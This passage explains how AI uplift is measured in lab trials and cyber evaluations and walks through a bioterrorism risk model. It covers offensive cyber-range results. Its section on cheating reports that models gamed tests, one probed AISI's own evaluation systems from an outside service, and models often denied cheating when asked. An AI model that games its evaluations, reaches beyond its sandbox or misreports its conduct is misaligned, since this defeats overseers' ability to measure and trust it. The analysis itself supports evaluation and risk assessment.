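The novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues received questions that experts had already written. In the laboratory, participants had to notice that something was wrong, decide which details mattered, put the question to the model and judge the answer themselves. This difference plausibly explains part of the gap between benchmark scores and laboratory results, and suggests that the gap could be smaller for trained biologists.

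Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but some hardly used AI at all, and 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between how much people used AI and whether they succeeded at the cell task. The estimate was again very imprecise, so heavier use might have helped a good deal or not at all.

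Between the second and the eighth week, participants with access to AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without access became more convinced that it would have helped them. Righetti suggests that a trial like this can underestimate what a model makes possible, because people may need months to learn how to use it and other companies may need months to build tools around it.

### From five tasks to a whole project

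A person who passed all the tasks would still be far from able to carry out a complete project. Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, which someone working alone would have to find. Participants didn't have to combine the results of the separate tasks. The researchers also simplified some of the work, particularly the DNA task, and they chose a virus that is easier to make than influenza and cannot reproduce by itself.

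Other features of the trial made success harder than it might be elsewhere. Participants had 156 hours in total, couldn't study the subject between sessions, and couldn't ask anyone for help. A real group might have months, several members and some previous training. But extra time and help would also benefit people without AI, so both success rates could rise without any increase in the uplift. The trial measures the difference AI makes under one set of conditions, and its success rates are weak evidence of how many people could complete a dangerous project.

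### Other laboratory studies and newer models

Hong and colleagues describe the few public studies of hands-on laboratory work before this trial as short, small (ten people or fewer), or both. In one pilot, employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a wet lab tried to make bacteria produce a human protein, some with an AI reasoning model and some with only the internet. The people with AI seemed to do slightly better, but there were only ten participants. With five people in each group, even four successes in one group and one in the other would not be a statistically significant difference. Pilots like this are useful for testing a study design, but they are too small to show whether AI helps.

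Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory. That finding fits the Active Site result, although it comes from researchers' normal work rather than a controlled comparison.

As of early November 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models. The newest evidence comes from tests of the models alone, which don't measure uplift. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which an AI agent interprets raw experimental data, including ambiguous images and conflicting observations. The tasks are closer to daily laboratory work than a quiz about published figures is, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra does better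 on them than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The lack of trials has more to do with the difficulty of finding people to run them than with money. The Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, which Righetti compares with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench and an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test. Trials with trained biologists would be even harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

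Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the faster benchmarks can be trusted. Companies would rely on benchmarks between trials, and tighten their safeguards if the next trial showed a problem. As he acknowledges, this works only if a company can still change its safeguards after release, which it can't do once people have downloaded an open-weight model. Trials will also keep lagging behind the models. Four new frontier models came out during the eight weeks that Active Site's participants worked.

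## Measuring cyber capabilities

A cyberattack, unlike laboratory work, takes place on computers, so an AI agent with suitable software can attempt one from start to finish. Evaluators can build a target, have the agent attack it and record how far it gets, often for a few hundred dollars or less per run. Most cyber evaluations work this way, so they measure a model's own ability rather than uplift.

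### Puzzles, real programs and simulated networks

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag tasks, a format from hacking competitions. The tester hides a string of characters, the flag, in a small system with a weakness, and the model succeeds if it returns the flag. *Cybench* (2024) collects 40 professional-level competition tasks and measures their difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve them, which was 24 hours and 54 minutes for the hardest task. In 2024, the best models usually solved tasks that had taken the first team 11 minutes or less, and failed all the longer ones unless they had guidance.

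The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own suite of short tasks at four difficulty levels. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the easiest tasks as requiring only a technical background and the hardest, at expert level, as corresponding to ten or more years' experience in cybersecurity. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at that level, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

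These tasks are quick to run and easy to grade. But the tester has already found and isolated the vulnerability, so a good result shows only that the model has a particular skill.

Tests on real software use larger programs, with flaws that developers made by accident. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tests agents as both attackers and defenders on real-world systems, and expresses the results in dollars. It is named after bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay people who report flaws. A price helps to separate trivial flaws from serious ones, although a company may pay far less for a report than an attacker could gain or a victim could lose. Testing defence also matters because the capability is dual-use, and RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* points out that tests of attack alone don't measure any help that AI gives defenders.

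ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, covers 41 recent flaws in part of the Chrome browser and gives credit for each milestone on the way to a working attack. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, used it to test Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32% but never reached the most serious milestone, at which an attacker could take over the target. The strongest models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Partial credit shows how close a model is to succeeding, but a reader who saw only the 32% might assume that some of the attacks had worked.

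Descriptions of real flaws are often public, so memorisation is a concern here too. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) compared models' scores on flaws that became public before and after the models' training data ended, and found no statistically significant difference. Memorisation therefore doesn't seem to explain the scores on that benchmark.

The most demanding tests are cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model has to complete many linked steps. An early failure can block every later step. If a model had a 95% chance of completing each of 32 steps and couldn't retry, it would finish all 32 in about one attempt in five. A range therefore tests whether a model can carry out a long plan and recover from mistakes, as well as whether it knows the individual techniques.

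A model's ranking can depend on the kind of test. On AISI's short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a cyber range, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the range result weaker evidence because it has few ranges, and it can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked a technical skill or lost track of a long task.

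### The time-horizon method

A percentage score depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks in the benchmark, so scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare. METR developed a method for software tasks that instead expresses ability as a length of time. Researchers have since applied it to cybersecurity.

They begin by finding out how long each task takes a skilled person, preferably by timing experts and otherwise by asking them for an estimate. They then run the model on every task, usually several times, and record how often it succeeds. Models tend to succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and the researchers fit a curve to this decline:

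Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the value of t at which its chance of success is one half), and k is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of t, so going from a one-hour task to a two-hour task adds as much difficulty as going from one minute to two.

Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at each of four task lengths, with these (invented) results:

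| Time the task takes a person | Successes out of 20 | Success rate | Rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 18 | 90% | 89% |
| 16 minutes | 13 | 65% | 67% |
| 64 minutes | 7 | 35% | 33% |
| 256 minutes | 2 | 10% | 11% |

The best fit has h = 32 minutes and k very close to 1. The 50% horizon is therefore 32 minutes, although no task took exactly that long. The 80% horizon is the task length at which successes outnumber failures four to one. With k = 1, that is a quarter of h, or 8 minutes. The 80% horizon is more relevant to a user who needs reliable results, but the 50% horizon may be more relevant to an attacker who can easily try again.

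The name "time horizon" is slightly misleading. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) stresses that it isn't the time an agent can work unattended. The model in the example might finish a 32-minute task in two minutes or in two hours.

Human time is also an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for a model. *Think Fast* (2026) applies the method to models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. It gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a 50% horizon of about 3 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 62 minutes. The interval is wide partly because the strongest models do well on some tasks that are slow for people but suit a language model, such as reading and judging a long record of what another agent did.

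### How fast the horizon grows

To estimate a trend, researchers plot the leading models' horizons against their release dates, on a scale where every doubling has the same height, and fit a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time. A horizon that doubles every 8 months grows almost threefold in a year, and one that doubles every 4.7 months grows almost sixfold.

AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months in November 2025, then at 4.7 months in February 2026 for models released since late 2024. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, leaving out any one model keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI couldn't say whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

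AISI's tests were too easy to measure the time horizons of the newest models precisely. The suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. The time horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 80%, and estimating it requires failures. Without enough of them, a horizon of 15 hours and one of 50 would produce much the same results.

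Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, produced a separate series of time-horizon estimates, using human task times that ten security professionals helped establish. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the horizon has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. The best models in the study, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had 50% horizons of about three hours.

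| | AISI | Lyptus Research |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | AISI's own suite of short tasks | 291 tasks |
| Human times | Timed for over a third of tasks, expert estimates for the rest | Ten professionals took part |
| Success rate | 80% (the November 2025 estimate also applied at 50%) | 50% |
| Limit per task | 2.5 million tokens | 2 million tokens |
| Doubling time | 8 months, later 4.7 months | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 months since 2024 |

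(Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and a token limit caps how much work it can do on a task.)

Putting both sets of horizons on one chart would be a mistake. The model in the worked example has a horizon of 32 minutes at a 50% success rate and 8 minutes at 80%, so switching from one series to the other could look like a fourfold loss of ability. Converting the figures would require knowing how steep each curve is, which depends on the tasks. Even converted figures might not be comparable, because an hour of work in one suite may be harder for a model than an hour in the other, and the two groups of experts may have worked at different speeds.

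Comparing doubling times is safer, because a constant difference between the suites would shift the line without changing its slope. But the slope also depends on the starting date, as the two Lyptus figures show. In the recent estimates, the horizon doubles about every five or six months, or faster. AISI also calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks. An earlier study, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), found a doubling time of about five months, when the best models' 50% horizon was only 6 minutes. Peters later listed the use of single attempts and estimated human times among the study's weaknesses. The agreement between these studies makes rapid growth hard to dismiss, though they test many of the same models and share a method.

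### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company with about 20 computers across four sections of its network. The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI and CAISI report these results, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run:

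| Model | Runs completed | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not stated |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | none reported | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 of 10 | 17 |

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model known to finish the range. By August, one of the two best closed models had completed 6 of its 10 runs and the other 7, and the most capable US models got through 28.5 steps on average.

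Ten runs give only a rough idea of a model's reliability. Three successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so the difference between 3 and 6 successes could easily be luck. A model that succeeds one time in five would fail all ten attempts about 11% of the time. The average number of steps completed uses more of the information from each run, but a model can get stuck for reasons unrelated to what the range is meant to test. In April, Mythos Preview failed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The model got stuck on the ordinary computers, so the failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The newer version completed that range in 3 of 10 runs.

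"The Last Ones" is also much easier to attack than a well-run company's network. It has no active defenders or defensive software, an agent is not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm, and the designers built in a route to the goal. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not tell from this test whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

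### A harder range

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a range with stronger security and no deliberate route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, never solved it. The agents received a goal but no directions, and they devised new techniques, which AISI hadn't seen on its earlier ranges.

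GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardened cyber range in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its fastest run took five hours. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

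Zero Energy answers the objection to "The Last Ones" that the models only followed a path laid out for them, but not the objection about defenders. The range ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI system responded to the attack. One Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the computers lacked the latest security updates. A configuration mistake also let the agents reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The network was small, had no real users and didn't use the cloud services that most organisations rely on.

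AISI nonetheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. This is reasonable as a claim about the models, which might have performed better with better tools, a larger budget or a human partner. But it doesn't show that real networks are at least as vulnerable as this one. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the design, warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But it also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

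Irregular, an outside evaluator, reached a more limited conclusion in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It found that the model consistently discovered and exploited serious flaws in various targets, but had no success against fully hardened ones. On tests of evading detection, the model scored 52%, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two evaluations need not conflict, because "hardened" has no standard meaning and the targets differed. If the model's ability to evade detection has hardly improved, tests on an unmonitored cyber range will overstate how much more dangerous it is than its predecessor.

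### Token budgets and tools

An agent that runs out of tokens fails the task, even if it could have solved it with more. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the hardest tasks first. No model finished "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens, 12 times the limit in AISI's time-horizon tests.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the leading models' 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The longest task in the suite took 12 hours in May, so unless AISI has added longer ones, the part of that estimate above 12 hours is extrapolated from the curve. Lyptus found a similar effect with a smaller increase in the limit. GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its limit went from 2 million to 10 million tokens.

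The token budget also affects the trend, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released in the past year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at the higher token limit. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports a doubling time of 40 to 50 days at the higher limit and 67 to 91 days at the lower one. These figures cover a shorter period than the 4.7-month estimate, so the budget explains only part of the difference between them.

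AISI uses the low limit because it makes models from different years comparable and leaves enough failures to fit a curve. But a government that wants to know what a well-funded attacker could do needs the result at a high limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting performance across a range of budgets instead of a single score.

Capping spending instead of tokens would change the comparison again. At list prices, 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. In *CyberGym-E2E*, doubling the budget per task from $5 to $10 raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 11.0% to 19.2%. The model did badly on small budgets because its tokens were expensive, but could achieve the best results on larger ones.

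A model's performance also depends on its scaffold, or harness, which is the software that lets it run commands, read the results and try again. AISI uses a simple scaffold for its time horizons and acknowledges that a better one would raise them. *CyberGym-E2E* also gave agents a second attempt at tasks they had failed. They solved some of these tasks when given a fresh start and feedback on what had gone wrong, but mostly repeated their mistakes without the feedback.

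Tools can also change who can use a capability. RAND gave people hacking challenges and found that some of the challenges were too hard for both novices and fairly technical users with 2025 chatbots. RAND says that with the models publicly available in 2026, anyone who can install Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can complete such challenges. Chatbot users have to carry out the advice themselves, much as the novices in the Active Site laboratory did, while an agent can do the work for them.

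These choices affect any later use of the scores. For example, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* uses Cybench and BountyBench results as inputs to its estimates of harm.

### What counts as success when a model cheats

Models sometimes break the rules to get the answer, for example by looking it up online or attacking the system that runs the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried this in some of its cyber tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

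A few such runs can greatly change a time horizon. Suppose the model in the worked example had cheated in eight of its 20 attempts at the longest tasks. Counting those attempts as failures gives the original 50% horizon of 32 minutes, discarding them gives 35 minutes, and counting them as successes gives 83 minutes. But counting them as successes lowers the 80% horizon from 8 minutes to 5, because the curve flattens to fit the extra successes.

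METR ran into this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested using the same standard scaffold, and published three estimates of the 50% horizon:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
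| Count as success | over 270 hours | not stated |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, for the same model and the same answers. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, and the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work. Counting the attempts as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if no shortcut had been available.

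METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and quoting 11.3 hours as GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon leaves out most of the uncertainty. METR relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly ahead of other leading models.

Successes that break a test's rules are even harder to interpret in cybersecurity. Finding a published solution shows little about a model's ability to attack anything. But breaking out of the assigned target takes real hacking skill, and a criminal wouldn't care about the rules of the test. In one AISI evaluation, a configuration error had made the task impossible, so the run counts as a failure on a scoresheet. But the model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage.

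AISI reads the records of its published tests to keep cheating from inflating the results, and it says that, to its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected. It can't rely on the models to report their own behaviour, since they often didn't admit to cheating when asked. AISI warns that evaluators under pressure to keep up with new releases may not have enough time to check the records by hand.

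## A worked model of bioterrorism risk

To turn the result of a laboratory trial into expected harm, an analyst also has to estimate how many people might attempt an attack, what other obstacles they would face and how many deaths would follow. Luca Righetti, a senior author on the Active Site trial, made these estimates for one kind of attack in GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. He estimates that the annual chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic is 0.15% at baseline and would be 1.05% if AI systems crossed two capability thresholds.

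The model has only six parameters, so anyone can check it with a calculator. Checking it reveals some inconsistencies and shows that only about a third of the rise comes directly from the kind of result a laboratory trial could produce.

### Six parameters and three groups

In the model, a lone attacker is one person, or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. An epidemic means more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years from a disease that spreads between people. The model leaves out states, larger groups, accidents and agents that don't spread, so Righetti suggests reading the result as a lower bound on total biological risk. He chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI could make the most difference to them.

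The model multiplies six numbers:

Expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

| Parameter | Meaning | Righetti's grade for the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A: actors | People with a given level of education and enough money for the equipment | High |
| L: laboratory success | Share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory | Low |
| O: operational success | Share of those who would also overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory | Medium |
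| R: yearly attempts | Share who begin a serious attempt in a given year, meaning at least a month of work | Low |
| E: take-off | Chance that a release causes an epidemic | Low |
| D: deaths | Number of people an epidemic would kill | High |

SaferAI's harm formula starts with the number of attackers and applies their success rate. Righetti instead starts with everyone who has the necessary education and money, estimates how many of them could carry out an attack, and then estimates how many of those would want to.

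He estimates the first four parameters separately for three groups: people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else who could afford the equipment. There are over 100 times as many STEM graduates as biology PhDs, but he thinks a PhD is 20 times as likely to succeed in the laboratory. If AI narrows that gap, the larger number of STEM graduates starts to matter.

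### Where the numbers come from

Righetti estimates the number of actors mostly from official statistics. About 2,600 people a year earn a relevant biology PhD in the United States. He multiplies this by 16 to include earlier graduates (with a discount for outdated skills), by 0.6 for the share who could spend $10,000 to $100,000 on equipment, and by 3.5 to cover the rest of the world. The product is about 87,000, which he gives as roughly 100,000 and then raises to 150,000 after comparing it with private sources. He uses similar steps to estimate that there are 20 million STEM graduates and 200 million other people.

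Laboratory success was much harder to estimate, because Righetti knew of no public study of how well non-experts perform such work. Some specialists told him that even a biology PhD would struggle outside their own field, while others said most novices could manage with online resources. One earlier report had put the chance of success at 0% to 5% for novices and 55% to 75% for highly skilled people. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed specialists and superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate forecasts). The specialists' median answers implied about 1% for STEM graduates and 11% for PhDs, and Righetti settled on 1% and 20% for the same two groups.

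Success also depends on how long people keep trying. Drawing on past terrorist plots and the survey, Righetti estimates that of the people who put in one month of work, about a third would last three months and 8% a year. He checked this against studies of diets and gym memberships. The survey answers imply that most of the STEM graduates who succeed would be among the few willing to work for a year or more. An AI system could therefore raise the group's success rate a lot only if it helped people who would otherwise give up after three to six months.

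He uses comparisons to estimate the chance of operational success, which covers obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory, releasing the virus and avoiding the police. Terrorists succeeded in 45% of 581 recorded attempts to obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, but individuals seeking biological agents succeeded in only 10 of 48. Two of 32 plots against US presidents since the Second World War injured the target, which he treats as a lower bound. Thieves succeeded in 18 of 23 sophisticated heists, which he treats as an upper bound. These comparisons are crude, but they at least rule out values near 0% or 100%. The model would represent DNA synthesis screening as a lower value of O.

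The estimate of yearly attempts is the weakest. Righetti uses 0.3 per million for PhDs, 0.03 per million for STEM graduates and 0.01 per million for everyone else. His 90% range for STEM graduates runs from a tenth of the central value to ten times that value. Public records may miss many plots. For one well-known poison, they show about 0.3 incidents a year in the United States, but some specialists believe more than 10 people a year intend to use it.

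The report also contradicts itself on this parameter. An appendix combines several methods to estimate a rate of about one person in a billion per year, 30 times lower than the main text's figure for STEM graduates. One comparison looks like a slip. The main text gives 32 plots against US presidents per 400 million person-years, but the appendix counts 32 plots among an average of 175 million adults since the war, which is one plot per 400 million person-years. The headline results use the main text's higher rates. If the rates for all three groups were 30 times lower, every risk estimate would be too.

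The take-off estimate multiplies three guesses: a 40% chance that at least one known virus design could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker identifies one that can, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. This gives 16%, which Righetti rounds up to 20%. He draws heavily on private conversations with experts and withholds the details because they are sensitive. That is sensible, but it means readers can't check the figure. Survey respondents were split on whether such a design exists, with many confident that it does and many others confident that it doesn't.

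No terrorist has yet caused an epidemic on this scale, so Righetti bases the estimated death toll on natural epidemics. The estimate is 2.5 million, with a 90% range from 100,000 to 10 million.

### The calculation by hand

In the table below, arrows show how the inputs change from the baseline to the AI scenario. "Attempts" counts only attempts by people able to complete them.

| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Everyone else | Total |
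|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | |
| Laboratory success (L) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% | |
| Operational success (O) | 67% | 26% | 26% | |
| **People able to attack (A × L × O)** | 20,100 → 40,200 | 52,000 → 572,000 | 52,000 → 520,000 | 124,100 → 1,132,200 |
| Yearly attempts per million (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 | |
| **Attempts per year** | 0.0060 → 0.0121 | 0.0016 → 0.0343 | 0.0005 → 0.0104 | 0.0081 → 0.0568 |
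| **Share of attempts** | 74% → 21% | 19% → 60% | 6% → 18% | |

At baseline, the model implies 0.0081 such attempts per year, or about one every 120 years. Multiplying that rate by the 20% chance of take-off gives a 0.16% chance of an epidemic per year. In the AI scenario, there is an attempt about every 18 years, and the annual chance of an epidemic is 1.1%. These results are close to the report's 0.15% and 1.05%.

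PhDs account for about three-quarters of the attempts at baseline. In the AI scenario, STEM graduates account for three-fifths, up from about a fifth, although Righetti assumes that AI helps PhDs too. This shift depends on his assumption that a PhD is ten times as likely as a STEM graduate to make an attempt. If PhDs made attempts at the graduates' baseline rate in both scenarios, the baseline risk would fall to 0.05% but the risk in the AI scenario would still be 0.92%, a 17-fold rise instead of a sevenfold one.

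### Two traps in the tables

The report's tables label the operational row as the percentage who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped", but the calculations use it as the percentage who get through. An earlier table lists almost the same numbers as success rates. Someone who believed the label would subtract each value from 100% and get 0.18% at baseline and 2.7% with AI. This mistake is easy to miss because it barely changes the baseline. It removes about half of the capable PhDs but nearly triples the number of capable people in the other two groups.

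The value for STEM graduates and everyone else also varies within the report. The main tables use 26%, the summary gives 33%, and the text describes raising the estimate to 50%, on the grounds that anyone who had succeeded in the laboratory would be unusually capable. The AI scenario comes to 1.4% if the value is 33%, and 2.0% if it is 50%. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the other parameters, but they are a reason not to rely on the digits after the decimal point in 1.05%.

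Multiplying the central values also doesn't exactly reproduce the published results, which come from a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation picks a random value for each parameter from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this 100,000 times. The report then gives the median, the result that half of the runs exceed. The two methods nearly agree on the chance of an epidemic. For the number of people able to attack at baseline, multiplying the central values gives 124,000 and the simulation gives 89,000.

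The gap is largest for deaths. A 0.16% chance of 2.5 million deaths comes to about 4,000 a year, twice GovAI's figure of 2,000. With AI, the hand calculation gives about 28,000, compared with 14,000 in the report. Much of the difference probably arises because 2.5 million is close to an average, which a few enormous epidemics pull upwards. A lognormal distribution (a skewed curve with a long upper tail) with the same 90% range has a median of 1 million but an average of about 2.7 million. Using 1 million gives about 1,600 deaths a year without AI and 11,000 with it, much closer to the published figures.

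The report therefore uses "expected deaths" to mean the median of the simulated results. Expected harm usually means the average, which would be higher.

### What AI would have to do first

The AI scenario doesn't describe any existing system. It applies only if two studies produce specified results.

The first is a randomised laboratory trial with 100 STEM graduates. They get three months, $100,000 and access to a basic laboratory to make a virus about as complex as influenza, from start to finish. One group may use the best available AI models without refusals. The other may use only models of roughly 2023 quality, along with the rest of the internet. The success rate has to be 10 percentage points higher in the group with the best models, and another team has to be able to replicate the finding. Active Site's trial, with different participants and simpler tasks, found no gain of that size.

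In the second study, STEM graduates have two weeks to write an attack plan with AI's help. A panel appointed by the US national security community must give the plans an average rating of at least 7 out of 9, which means "satisfactory". In an earlier RAND study that used the same scale, teams with only the internet averaged 3.5.

Surprisingly, the second result doesn't change any number in the table, although it is one of the scenario's two conditions. Righetti explains that two effects roughly cancel out. At baseline, the 1% of graduates who succeed in the laboratory are probably unusually talented and determined, so they would also be good at the rest of the work. If 11% succeeded, the average member of the group would be less capable, but AI would help with the planning. The assumption that these effects cancel out is plausible, but he doesn't derive it from data, and a trial of laboratory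 skills couldn't test it.

Nor does the first result justify all the changes to L and R. Adding the changes one at a time shows how much each contributes:

| Assumption added | Chance of an epidemic per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.16% | |
| Laboratory success of STEM graduates rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% | The trial result |
| Laboratory success doubles for PhDs and rises tenfold for everyone else | 0.69% | Judgement |
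| STEM graduates and everyone else become twice as likely to try | 1.14% | Judgement |

Estimating even the first change requires extrapolating from trial participants to real attackers. Participants in a trial get money, equipment and three months to work, but Righetti estimates that only about a third of would-be attackers who put in a month would persist for three. A gain of 10 points among people who keep going may therefore be a smaller gain among everyone who starts. But AI might also persuade people to persist longer, which the model doesn't include.

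A further scenario adds the ability to discover new viruses with epidemic potential. Righetti raises the chance of take-off from 20% to 30% and the number of deaths per epidemic from 2.5 million to 10 million. The chance of an epidemic then reaches 1.3% a year, and deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000, mainly because each epidemic would kill more people.

### Why capability and motivation multiply

The formula multiplies L by R because a person adds risk only if they are able to make a virus and might want to. In the AI scenario, laboratory success becomes 11 times as common among STEM graduates and attempts become twice as common, so the number of attempts by capable graduates rises 22-fold.

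The whole model shows the same effect. On their own, all the changes in laboratory success add 0.53 percentage points to the baseline yearly risk, and the changes in motivation add 0.04 points. Making both sets of changes adds 0.97 points, so about two-fifths of the rise comes from the interaction between them.

GovAI shows this with larger changes for STEM graduates. The median stays below 10,000 deaths a year if only their laboratory success rate rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their attempt rate rises to one per million. If both rise, the median exceeds 100,000.

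Righetti links the two because people are more likely to try something when they expect it to work. Someone who thought a project would take a year and had a 1% chance of success would probably lose interest, but might reconsider if it took three months and had a 20% chance. This makes sense, but there is evidence against a simple link. Most terrorists are not trying to kill as many people as possible, and those who are already have easier methods. The doubling of attempt rates is a guess about how these considerations balance, and no test of an AI model can measure it.

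### What the reviewers thought

In March and April 2025, six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed a draft and entered their own estimates in an interactive version of the model. Righetti looked for experts with differing published views and didn't choose them at random. He advised the reviewers to spend about five hours, and paid each expert $1,000 and each superforecaster $400. After seeing the product of their inputs, reviewers could give a different overall answer if they didn't trust it. They then read a summary of everyone's results and reasons and could revise their answers.

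The table gives central estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets. For the reviewers, each figure is the median of the individual answers.

| | Righetti | All 11 reviewers | The six experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance, baseline | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.2% (0.01% to 1%) |
| Yearly chance, AI scenario | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) | 0.6% (0.08% to 4.3%) |
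| Deaths per year, baseline | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 5,000 (58 to 237,000) |
| Deaths per year, AI scenario | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) | 7,000 (500 to 550,000) |

(A summary on GovAI's website gives the author's conclusion as a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, with about 10,000 expected deaths a year. The percentages match the reviewers' medians rather than the author's estimates in the full report.)

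Righetti's two scenarios use the same numbers for actors and take-off, so if take-off is less likely than he thinks, both results fall. The overlap between their ranges therefore doesn't mean that AI might make no difference. The ranges widen as the model moves from counting people to predicting events. For the median reviewer, the top of the range is about 10 times the bottom for the number of capable people, 100 times for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 times for deaths.

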